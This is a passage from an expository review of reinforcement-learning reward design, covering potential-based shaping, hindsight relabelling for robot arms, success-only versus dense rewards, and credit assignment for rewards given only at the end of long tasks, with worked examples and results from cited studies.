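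They start from UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm with a count-based exploration bonus. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function, along with a factor β that says how far too low the estimate might be:

$$V^{*}(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

The modified algorithm makes the exploration bonus roughly proportional to the estimate Ṽ, so states with low estimated value get smaller bonuses. It also caps the value it assigns to each state at βṼ(s). If the agent has found a route worth 3 and an unexplored region has a cap of 2, the agent can ignore that region. The original algorithm might start by valuing the region at 100, the most that a 100-step episode could earn, and would have to keep visiting it until that value fell below 3.

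Gupta and colleagues measure learning efficiency by *regret*, the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not following the best policy from the start. For states that the estimate helps to rule out, their bound on regret grows only with the logarithm of T. For the other states, it grows with the square root of T, as it does for the original algorithm. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, the square root increases tenfold, while the logarithm increases by only half. The reduction in regret can be large if the estimate rules out most states, but it shrinks as β grows, because a larger β loosens the caps and they rule out fewer states.

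This is good evidence that approximate knowledge of values can save data, but the algorithm never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. It uses the designer's estimate to control exploration directly, and it needs an environment with few enough states to count. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) comes closer to ordinary shaping. It calculates upper bounds on the optimal values from existing records of behaviour, then uses those bounds as potentials for an optimistic Q-learning agent. The paper proves a smaller upper bound on the growth of this agent's regret than the one for the same agent without shaping. Potentials that are too high keep the agent optimistic, which fits Wiewiora's warning about low initial estimates.

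In experiments, shaping based on potentials can still hurt learning. *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents to follow safety rules, tests two such schemes in a grid world called Colour Bomb. With the paper's own algorithm, an automated scheme made learning slightly unstable and led to a worse final policy. With another algorithm, QL-λ, the agent collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. The other scheme, which the researchers adapted from a method for replaying experience, improved the results of both algorithms. One grid world can't establish how common such failures are, but the guarantee about the best policy didn't prevent them here.

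### What designers use instead

Gupta and colleagues write that unbiased potential-based shaping is "rarely used in practice", and that most applications rely on heuristic rewards that may change the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its rewards, which are written by language models, also lack the potential form and aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Some of them include penalties for lack of progress. The paper considers one-time bonuses for milestones less risky than bonuses at every step, which can make longer episodes earn more reward. Even a one-time bonus, however, can change which behaviour earns more.

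Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023) and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check was for shaping that isn't known to be safe. A driving reward typically adds up terms for progress, speed, comfort and collisions, so a badly chosen weight can make a policy that crashes more often score higher.

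Designers usually arrive at such weights by training an agent, looking at what it does, adjusting the reward and trying again. Booth and colleagues studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using the grid world with food and water from Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiment. They found that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm, so that it works well with that algorithm but poorly with another, or with the same algorithm at different settings. They also found overfitting when they watched experts design rewards for the task.

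The experts also tended to judge each state and action on its own, although the agent maximizes the total reward over an episode. The bicycle reward has the same flaw. Riding toward the target is better than riding away from it at any given moment, and the problem appears only when the rewards are added up over a whole lap.

Overfitting also makes it hard to know whether a task needs a progress reward, since the answer may depend on the algorithm. About twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's experiments, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance the bicycle and steer it to the target without shaping.

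## Robot arms that learned better from success alone

In two studies of robot arms, a success-only reward produced better results than a denser one once the agents could learn from it. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues changed what an agent learns from a failed attempt. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues kept a standard algorithm and looked for conditions in which random movements reach the goal often enough for the agent to learn.

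### Learning from the wrong goal

Andrychowicz's team at OpenAI introduced their method with a toy task called bit-flipping. In each episode, the agent sees a new starting row of *n* bits and a new target row. It flips one bit per step for *n* steps, and the reward is −1 on every step until the row matches the target.

An agent acting at random sees at most *n* + 1 of the 2^n possible rows in an episode, so its chance of hitting the target is at most 1 in 585 with 13 bits and 1 in 22 trillion with 50. A bonus for novelty wouldn't help much, because the agent already sees new rows all the time and there are far too many to visit.

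DQN, the Atari algorithm, solved the task with up to 13 bits. With hindsight experience replay, it solved the task with up to 50. Here is how the method works with five bits:

1. The row starts at 00000 and the target is 11010. The agent flips bits 1, 3, 3, 5 and 2, and finishes at 11001. It never matched the target, so all five rewards are −1.
2. The program stores these five steps in the replay buffer, the collection of past steps that DQN learns from.
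3. It stores the same five steps again, but with 11001 as the target, and recalculates the rewards. The first four are still −1 and the last is now 0.
4. DQN trains on random samples from the buffer, which contains both versions.

The second version is a valid record because the target influences which bits the agent flips but not what a flip does. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning is off-policy because its update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

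The relabelled episode includes a successful example of flipping the second bit when the row is 10001 and the target is 11001. With 50 bits, this example would be nearly useless to an agent that kept a table with a separate estimate for each pair of rows, because it would almost never meet the same pair again. A neural network that takes both rows as input can learn a more general rule, such as flipping bits that differ from the target, and can then reach targets it has never reached before.

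Policy-gradient methods normally learn only from actions that the current policy chose for the current goal. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, adapted relabelling to them by weighting each reward according to how likely the actions before it would have been under the new goal:

$$\prod_k \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}$$

Here *g′* is the goal the agent was pursuing and *g* is the new one. With 8 bits, an ordinary policy gradient learned the task, but took longer than the version with relabelling. With 16 bits, it did no better than chance, while the version with relabelling learned reliably. A random agent could succeed in at most 1 in 25 episodes with 8 bits, and at most 1 in 3,600 with 16.

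### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then turned to a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. They gave it three tasks:

- **Pushing:** move a box across a table to a target position, with the fingers locked.
- **Sliding:** hit a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach and stops there.
- **Pick-and-place:** grasp a box and lift it to a target in the air.

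The reward was 0 when the object was within a set distance of its target and −1 otherwise. The learning algorithm was DDPG, which the Lego study also used.

DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. With a count-based bonus for unfamiliar positions, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two, even after the researchers searched for the best weight and grid size. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

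The choice of new goals mattered on the sliding task. The simplest version uses the object's final position as the new goal. A better version relabels each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the episode, and only this version solved sliding almost perfectly. Using more than eight made the results worse because too little of the buffer then used the original goals.

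Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same target, although the arm learned faster when the targets varied. Training on several targets can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who cares about only one.

In pick-and-place, half of the training episodes began from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Without this, the researchers couldn't train any policy for the task. They later found that they could drop the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air.

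The pushing agent also exploited a flaw in the simulator. It pressed the box into the table, and the simulated contact forces threw the box out onto the target. The success check was correct because the box was in the right place, but no real arm could have put it there that way. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping objects, so the reward for pushing was no longer strictly success-only.

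They then tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot, which used a camera to locate the box. It succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Distance rewards on the same tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success-only reward with rewards based on the object's distance from its target:

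$$r = \lambda\,|g - s|^p - |g - s'|^p$$

Here *g* is the target, *s* and *s′* are the object's positions before and after the step, and *p* is 1 or 2. With λ = 0, the reward is the negative of the remaining distance or of its square. With λ = 1, it is the progress made on that step. None of these rewards led to success on any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper toward the object didn't help either.

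The researchers give two possible reasons. First, the agent was optimizing something quite different from the test of success, which was whether the object was close enough to the target at the end of the episode. Second, distance rewards penalize an agent for moving the box the wrong way, which can discourage it from experimenting. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

A short calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose the box is a distance *d* from its target and a clumsy arm knocks it a distance δ across the table in a random direction. The average squared distance afterwards is

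$$d^2 + \delta^2$$

so touching the box makes things worse on average until the arm has some control over where it goes. The average plain distance rises too. Under the success-only reward, the agent gets −1 wherever the misplaced box is, so it can knock the box about for free.

These failures are not evidence against the potential-based shaping described in the previous section. With λ = 1, the reward looks like a shaping term with γ = 1, but it replaced the original reward, and the shaping theorem applies only to a term added to the original reward. Without discounting, the replacement reward adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance (or the difference of their squares), with nothing extra for getting close enough to succeed. The arms also trained with γ = 0.98, which would have required a different shaping term.

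A year later, several of the same researchers qualified the result. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, tested slightly different versions of the Fetch tasks along with an easy reaching task. This time the arm did learn from distance rewards when it used relabelling, but it learned better from success alone. Apart from the reaching task, which every combination solved, the two studies compare as follows:

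| | Success-only reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, without relabelling | Solved no task | Solved no task |
| 2017, with relabelling | Solved all three tasks | Solved no task |
| 2018, without relabelling | Usually harder to learn from | Usually easier to learn from |
| 2018, with relabelling | Best results | Learned, but less well |

The complete failure of distance rewards in 2017 must therefore have depended on details of the setup. The reversal in the 2018 results is more informative. A distance reward helps mainly because it varies before the agent has succeeded. Relabelling also provides that variation, so an agent trained with relabelling gains much less from a distance reward and still has to deal with its drawbacks.

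Plappert and colleagues suggest that distance rewards have two drawbacks. They are harder to learn from, because the agent has to predict a complicated function of distances and angles instead of only estimating whether a situation leads to success or failure. They also favour the most direct route. When a simulated hand has to turn an object, it may be better to get a good grip first, which earns nothing under a distance reward. Success-only rewards also worked much better on those hand tasks when combined with relabelling. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations* (2019) found the same ordering on arm and hand tasks.

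Success-only rewards have less of an advantage over a carefully designed dense reward. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained up to eight simulated arms to share 40 target positions without colliding. Their relabelling program takes a failed episode and moves some of the targets to places the arms had passed through. This worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, so they used relabelling alone because it was simpler, with no shaped reward to design and tune.

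### What relabelling needs

Relabelling works only if, for any state, the program can identify a goal that the state satisfies and recalculate the reward for that goal. Identifying a goal is trivial in the Fetch tasks, since the goal is a position and the simulator provides the object's position. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists the usual assumptions as a success-or-failure reward for each goal and a known function from each state to the one goal it achieves, then studies settings where these assumptions don't hold.

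Relabelling also works only if the agent's failures include something useful. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) repeated pick-and-place without the recorded grasp, and relabelling alone never solved it. Random movements almost never grasp the box. If the box never leaves the table, every relabelled goal is on the table too, and the agent gets no examples of lifting. Relabelling alone also had a 0% success rate at stacking two blocks.

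Nair's team added 100 human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, and trained the policy partly to imitate them. With the reward still given only for success, the success rate rose to 99% for stacks of two and three blocks. Without relabelling, the success rate at three blocks was zero even with the demonstrations.

For taller stacks, Nair and colleagues also tried a reward that increased with each block in place. Without the imitation term, an agent facing a stack of four learned to place one more block and then stop. Continuing risked knocking over the blocks already earning it reward. The Lego arm had the same problem with holding its brick.

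Relabelling can be misleading when outcomes are random. Plappert and colleagues describe a hypothetical action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabelling treats whatever state the agent lands in as the goal, so the action appears to succeed every time, although it would almost never reach a goal chosen in advance. They hadn't seen this problem in practice.

Finding the new goal is harder when the robot follows written instructions, because no sensor reports which instruction a failed attempt happened to carry out. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to find the new goal for robots whose policies had already learned from demonstrations. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the model can relabel the attempt "put the tape in the bowl".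 The model receives a video and a list of the objects present, and can also answer that nothing meaningful happened. It then grades every attempt in the same group against the new instruction, giving unclear cases 0.5.

On simulated tasks that differed from the demonstrations, this method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the best performance from training on the original success reward alone. It also beat a learned reward for progress toward the original instruction. On a real Franka arm, the success rate for the green container rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling.

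Xu and colleagues tested whether varied rewards alone explained the benefit. On a task of closing a microwave, they shuffled the new instructions between groups and left the rewards unchanged. The success rate fell from 94% to 0%, so the instructions had to match what the robot had done. The exact correction from Rauber and colleagues failed over these long episodes because multiplying so many ratios gave a typical weight of about 2 in a trillion. Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable. The method still has little to learn from if the robot fails the same way every time.

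### A penalty for every step

Vasan and colleagues left the goals alone and compared three ways to reward a simulated two-joint arm for moving its fingertip to a target:

| Reward | Outside the target | Inside the target | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance | 1 per step | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 | 1 per step | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 per step | – | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

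Thirty agents trained with each reward, all using the standard algorithm SAC with the same settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. Learning was slower with the minimum-time reward and varied more between runs.

The final policies ranked in the opposite order. Agents trained on the minimum-time reward reached a large target about three times as quickly as agents trained on the guiding reward, and a small target about twice as quickly. They also stayed inside the target longer. When the researchers scored all the policies with the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched those trained on it for the large target and beat them for the small one.

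It would be easy to conclude that sparse rewards lead to better policies, but the contact reward is also sparse and success-only. Its policies were about as good as the guiding ones, or slightly better, and clearly worse than the minimum-time ones. The contact and minimum-time rewards even express the same preference for speed. If an agent reaches the target after *t* steps and stays there, its discounted returns are approximately

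$$\text{contact: } \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{minimum-time: } \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

These differ only by a constant, which is 100 at the γ of 0.99 that Vasan and colleagues used, so arriving 10 steps sooner is worth the same under both.

The difference therefore probably comes from how the agents learned. A minimum-time agent starts a new episode as soon as it succeeds. A contact agent that arrives after 50 steps spends the other 950 on the target, so it gets much less practice at reaching. Only the minimum-time agent had to almost stop, which may explain why it stayed in place better. The constant −1 may also have encouraged exploration by making the initial estimates optimistic, as in the food-and-water experiment. All of these factors changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

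On two real arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the guiding ones and stayed on the target only slightly longer. Other studies also give a mixed picture:

- *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With −1 per step and 100 for success, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but ended up performing equally well.
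- *Real-time Dexterous Telemanipulation with an End-Effect-Oriented Learning-based Approach* (2024) reports a success rate of about 0.8 with a sparse reward and 0.7 with a dense one for a robot hand. The dense version had a stricter definition of success, however, and neither policy was consistently better at following a moving goal.
- Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, started with a success-only reward and added potential-based shaping later in training. On robot-arm and navigation tasks, this worked better than using either type of reward throughout.

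These results support Vasan's finding that dense rewards speed up early learning. They give much weaker support to the idea that success-only rewards generally lead to better final policies.

### When failure ends the penalties

A reward of −1 per step is safe only if the agent can't avoid penalties by failing early. Suppose a walking robot needs 40 steps to reach a door, and the episode also ends if it falls over. Reaching the door gives a total reward of −40 and falling on the fifth step gives −5, so the best policy is to fall over immediately, even for a robot that can walk perfectly.

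The designer can fix this with a large enough penalty for falling. With discounting, a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, makes a fall at any time exactly as bad as never reaching the door. A fall on the fifth step then gives a total of −100, while reaching the door after 40 steps gives about −33.

Vasan and colleagues avoid the problem by continuing the episode after a failed attempt. If the arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, keeps the same target and receives a penalty. In their example, the time limit is 100 steps and the reset penalty is 20. An agent that times out three times and then succeeds after another 25 steps gets a return of −385. The Fetch arms in the 2017 study also could not end an episode early by failing, because every episode lasted 50 steps regardless of the outcome.

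*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 survey, describes another common reward, which is 1 for an ending in success, −1 for an ending in failure and 0 on every other step. The robot then gains nothing by falling over. But if it falls in more than half of its attempts to reach the door, its expected return is negative, and it does better by standing still.

### How many chance successes are enough

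Before training with the minimum-time reward, Vasan and colleagues let the untrained agent move at random for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the target. As a rule of thumb, they expect good learning if it succeeds at least 10 times.

The number comes from the size of the replay buffer. At one success per 2,000 steps, a buffer of 100,000 steps contains about 50 successes. Each update uses 256 steps from the buffer, so about one update in eight includes a success. On a robot that acts 25 times a second, the test takes just over 13 minutes.

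The number of chance successes depends on the time limit. If the limit is too short, the arm may not have time to reach the target, but if it is too long, the arm can spend most of its time stuck in an unhelpful position. In simulation, the researchers tried several limits on four tasks, with 30 runs for each, and found that agents learned better with limits that gave more chance successes. They recommend tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning algorithm. Changing the limit doesn't change the task, because running out of time doesn't end the episode.

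They then trained four real robots from camera images, starting from scratch:

| Robot | Task | Time limit | Chance successes in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring its camera close to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 seconds | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 |
| UR5 arm | Move its fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 6 seconds | 14.4 |
| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 15 seconds | 18.8 |
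| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Drive up to its charger | 30 seconds | 11 |

All four robots learned their tasks. Three needed roughly an hour of movement and Vector needed about four and a half hours, not counting resets and charging. The researchers chose the time limits to pass the test, so these results show that passing was enough on these tasks, but they give little evidence about what happens below the test's threshold of 10. The tasks were also much easier to complete by chance than most in earlier sections. With a 6-second limit, the Franka arm reached the bean bag by chance in about 9% of attempts.

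A theoretical model by Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, suggests why the initial success rate matters so much. Their agent makes a series of movements and gets a high reward only if it finishes near a target. If it initially aims far from the target, learning takes a time roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the initial error divided by the effective size of the target, which includes the random variation in the agent's movements. Increasing *d* from 4 to 5 makes learning take more than fifty times as long. Dividing the journey into more steps makes almost no difference, because the movements simply add up and an error in one can cancel an error in another. On the chain of exact actions, where a single mistake is fatal, extra steps make success exponentially rarer.

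In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found a similar predictor for small language models trained on a puzzle. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded at least once, calculated before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning. This threshold changed with the learning rate, optimizer and model size, so neither 35 nor Vasan's 10 applies universally. If the action succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, getting 35 successful groups takes about 35,000 attempts with groups of 8, and only slightly more with groups of 64.

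## Long tasks graded once at the end

An agent that succeeds in half of its attempts has overcome the obstacle that stopped most of the agents discussed so far. It can still learn very slowly if each attempt involves many actions and only one grade at the end, because the grade does not indicate which actions earned it.

### One grade for a hundred choices

Suppose an agent makes 100 separate choices, each between two options. Only one choice, say the 37th, affects the outcome. The agent gets a grade of 1 if that choice is correct and 0 otherwise. At first it chooses at random, so it succeeds half the time, and the baseline in the policy-gradient rule is 0.5.

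If each choice has its own parameter and the step size is 1, every episode changes every parameter by 0.25. The 37th choice's parameter always moves in the right direction, because a success makes the correct option more likely and a failure makes the wrong one less likely. The other 99 parameters move in random directions, because those choices had no effect on the grade.

Together, the 99 random changes form a vector about ten times as long as the useful change (√99 ≈ 9.95). Averaging over *n* episodes shrinks the random part by a factor of √*n*, so it is the same size as the useful change after 99 episodes. With 1,000 choices, that takes 999 episodes. The random changes are harmless in this example because they only move parameters that don't matter. But in a neural network, different choices share parameters, so a random change to the 12th choice can also alter the 37th.

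Noise also slows learning when every choice affects the grade. Suppose the grade is the number of correct choices out of 100. The average update still moves each parameter by 0.25 in the right direction, but luck in the other 99 choices adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The agent needs to average about 400 episodes before the average update is twice the size of the noise, and about 4,000 if there are 1,000 choices. If the agent instead received a separate point for each correct choice, and credited each choice only with its own point, one episode would move all 100 parameters in the right direction.

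The grades contain the missing information. In the first version, someone could write down all the choices in 14 episodes and look for one that always matched the grade. About 99% of the time, only the 37th choice would match in every episode. The policy gradient doesn't make this comparison; it adds up the updates and relies on the errors to cancel.

### Value estimates and the discount

Value-based methods have a different problem. Simple Q-learning, as the first section explained, moves credit back only one step per success. If the agent repeats the same successful path, with a final reward of 1 and no discounting, the estimate for the action *k* steps from the end after *n* episodes is

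$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ heads in } n \text{ tosses})$$

for a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size. The estimate gets halfway to its final value after about *k*/α episodes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, that is 10,000 successful episodes. Updating from several steps at once shortens the wait.

Discounting causes a further problem that more episodes can't fix. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away shrinks to

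$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

of its size. If the network's estimates are typically off by 0.01, that error is more than 200 times as large as the difference between succeeding and failing. At γ = 0.9999, the same reward keeps 90% of its size.

### Skiing

In the Atari game *Skiing*, the player skis downhill through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The reward comes only at the end and is proportional to that time (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, *Agent57*, 2020). Every finished run therefore gets an informative grade, but the agent may have missed a gate hundreds of actions before the penalty for it arrives.

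| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | −3,272 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 |
| Human average | −4,337 |
| Random play | −17,098 |
| R2D2 | −17,798 |
| NGU | −24,271 |
| MuZero | −29,968 |

R2D2 is a version of Q-learning with a memory, and NGU adds a novelty bonus to R2D2. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model of the game. All three beat the human average on at least 51 of the 57 standard Atari games, but here they did worse than random play.

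The discount may be part of the reason. The reward is negative and comes at the end, so the later a run finishes, the more discounting shrinks its penalty. If the score counts hundredths of a second, as its size suggests, the best possible run takes 32.7 seconds, or about 490 actions. At γ = 0.997, which NGU used for the game's own reward, that run's score of −3,272 is worth about −750 at the start. A skier who passes every gate but takes 2,000 actions scores −13,333, which is worth about −33, so the slow run has the higher discounted return. At γ = 0.9999 the two runs are worth about −3,100 and −10,900, and the faster one has the higher return.

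Agent57 extends NGU by training 32 policies, each with its own discount between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own weight on the novelty bonus. Before each episode, a controller chooses which policy plays, usually favouring those with the best recent scores. It compares undiscounted scores, so it has no bias toward slow runs. On Skiing, it quickly settled on policies with a high discount. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future game reward and future novelty, and trains its memory on longer stretches of play.

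Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested some of these changes separately. R2D2 with a fixed discount of 0.9999 scored −4,596, close to the human average. They write that it beat that average, but in their table it is slightly below. R2D2 with the controller but no novelty bonus scored −3,851, at least as good as Agent57. NGU with separate networks but no controller scored −19,818. Skiing therefore needed a longer horizon, and better exploration made little difference.

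Using the high discount factor on every game made training unstable. It also makes returns noisier, because later rewards count almost fully. Agent57 passed the human average on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to do so on Skiing.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned credit assignment into a prediction problem, much like the comparison of written records above. Their program trains a neural network with a memory to predict an episode's final return from what has happened so far. It then rewards the agent whenever the prediction changes:

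$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

Here ĝ is the predicted return. In the example where only the 37th choice matters, a well-trained network predicts 0.5 for the first 36 choices. At the 37th, the prediction rises to 1 or drops to 0, so the agent immediately receives +0.5 or −0.5. The remaining choices bring no reward.

These rewards replace the one at the end. A final correction makes up for any error in the predictions, so each episode has the same total as before and the best policy doesn't change. If the predictions are good enough, the expected reward for a step is the difference between successive action values:

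$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so the agent can estimate an action's value by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. As with shaping, an algorithm that uses only the total return does not benefit.

The network can predict the return accurately without crediting the actions that led to it. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door, and each state shows whether it has the key. The network could predict success from the last state alone and give no credit for picking up the key. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the differences between successive states as input. The key appears in these differences only at the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember that step to predict success.

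They first tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose weaknesses in other methods. In one, the agent chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves at random, earning points that it receives only at the end. The random points make it hard to tell which branch is better, as in the hundred-choice example. In another, the agent has to run towards a bomb and defuse it, even though each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty.

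The third task has 20 moves, of which only the first two matter. The best pair costs 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. These are the average numbers of episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return:

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| RUDDER | about 1,000 |
| Best version of look-back advice, a form of shaping | about 36,000 |
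| Potential-based shaping | 170,000 to 190,000 |
| Q-learning that updates several steps at once | about 187,000 |

The shaping methods used potentials based on RUDDER's own redistribution. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, they were slow because they keep the original late reward, which still has to spread back to the early moves. (An exact potential would cancel that reward on the last step, but an approximate one leaves some of it behind.)

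The results on Atari were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores on 29 of 52 games and lower ones on 23. It did best on games with long delays, raising the score on Bowling from 56 to 192 and on Seaquest from 1,616 to 4,770. The score on Hero fell by more than half, which the researchers attribute to the network assigning rewards to the wrong events.

RUDDER made no difference on Skiing, where PPO scored −29,977 without it and −29,978 with it. Two details of the setup may explain this. The prediction network trained on chunks of 512 steps, barely longer than a perfect run, so a missed gate and the final reward could easily fall in different chunks. The network also needs episodes with different returns, and an agent that nearly always scores about −30,000 produces few of them.

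*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two later methods that simplified the idea. One fits a reward for every step so that the rewards add up to the observed return, and the other divides the return equally among the steps.

### How much information a late grade loses

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the first of these methods can work well when the agent learns from a fixed set of records. It chooses the step rewards $\hat r$ that best match the total R of each recorded episode:

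$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

With *n* episodes of H steps, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(\text{number of candidate reward functions})}{n}}$$

C measures how well the records cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the records contain the pair.

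This can work if the records contain many routes into and out of the same state. An overestimate at one step could hide an underestimate at another, but errors that cancel along one route will usually show up on other routes.

Importantly, C compares single steps. Suppose the records contain random choices, and an agent is evaluating a policy that gets all 100 choices right. At each step, the policy takes the correct action twice as often as it appears in the records, so C is 2. Comparing whole episodes would give a ratio of 2^100, which would make the bound useless.

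Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome feedback is no harder than learning from step feedback, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the task. That factor can be large. The number of episodes in their bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is a million for a 100-step task, although the number actually needed may be much smaller.

The guarantee also becomes much weaker for a language model that chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its state is all the text so far, so once two answers differ, they almost never reach the same state again. This makes comparing steps nearly the same as comparing whole episodes, and C can be exponentially large.

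An agent that collects its own data has the further problem of choosing what to try. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case that needs at most about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring logarithms, to get within ε of the best return. Here *d* is roughly the number of unknown parameters, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if one fixed mixture of situations covers whatever any policy might encounter. The algorithm estimates step rewards and action values together. Estimating the rewards first can leave the agent stuck in an area where it collects no useful data. The bound counts episodes and not computing time, and the algorithm involves an optimization that is hard to carry out in practice.

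Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than feedback on each step, even in a two-step task. In their example, the agent knows how its actions change the state, and a simple function with *d* parameters determines the reward. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes if the agent sees the reward for each step, but every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in *d* if it sees only the total. This task must have very poor coverage or violate another assumption of the favourable bound. A two-step task has almost no delay, so the difficulty comes from seeing only the sum of the two rewards.

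### A small target and a late reward

Vastola and Rajan's model, which the previous section used to explain the importance of the initial success rate, separates the effect of a late reward from the effect of a small target. An agent in D dimensions chooses a series of velocities $u_t$, each lasting Δt, and ends up at position $x_T$. Its return is

$$G = g\,A\,\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\delta^2\right) - \tfrac12\,c\,\Delta t\sum_t |u_t|^2$$

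The first term rewards finishing near the target. It depends on δ, the distance between $x_T$ and the target, and becomes more concentrated around the target as κ increases. The factor A = (κ/2π)^(D/2) keeps the total reward over all positions constant as κ changes. The second term is a small penalty for effort.

Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the effective target size. If the effort charge is negligible, a policy gradient reduces E at the rate

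$$\frac{dE}{d\tau} = -K\,E\,e^{-E/2}$$

where τ is training time and K depends on the learning rate, the reward and the target. The exponential factor reflects how rarely the agent lands near the target. The error shrinks about 6,500 times more slowly at E = 25 than at E = 1. The number of steps doesn't appear in the equation, but the number of dimensions does matter. If the agent starts two target sizes away in every dimension, each extra dimension makes learning take roughly 18 times as long.

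Once the agent is close to the target, the parameter $b_t$ that controls its average movement at step *t* changes approximately as

$$\frac{db_t}{d\tau} = \eta\left[-\frac{c}{T}\,b_t + g'\,(b^f - \bar b)\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate, T is the length of the episode, $\bar b$ is the average endpoint, $b^f$ is the target and *g′* is the strength of the reward near the target. The error in the endpoint shrinks at a rate proportional to *g′* + *c*/T, while differences between the steps shrink at a rate proportional to *c*/T. The agent therefore first learns to reach the target by a crooked path, and later straightens the path to save effort. The late reward adds only this second phase, and its rate doesn't depend on the number of steps either.

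Three assumptions limit how far this result applies. First, the agent chooses all its velocities without seeing what the earlier ones did, and errors in them can cancel out. But a skier can't go back for a missed gate, and a wrong turn changes which movements are right afterwards.

Second, the model increases the learning rate in proportion to the number of steps. Without that adjustment, a task with ten times as many steps would take ten times as long to learn.

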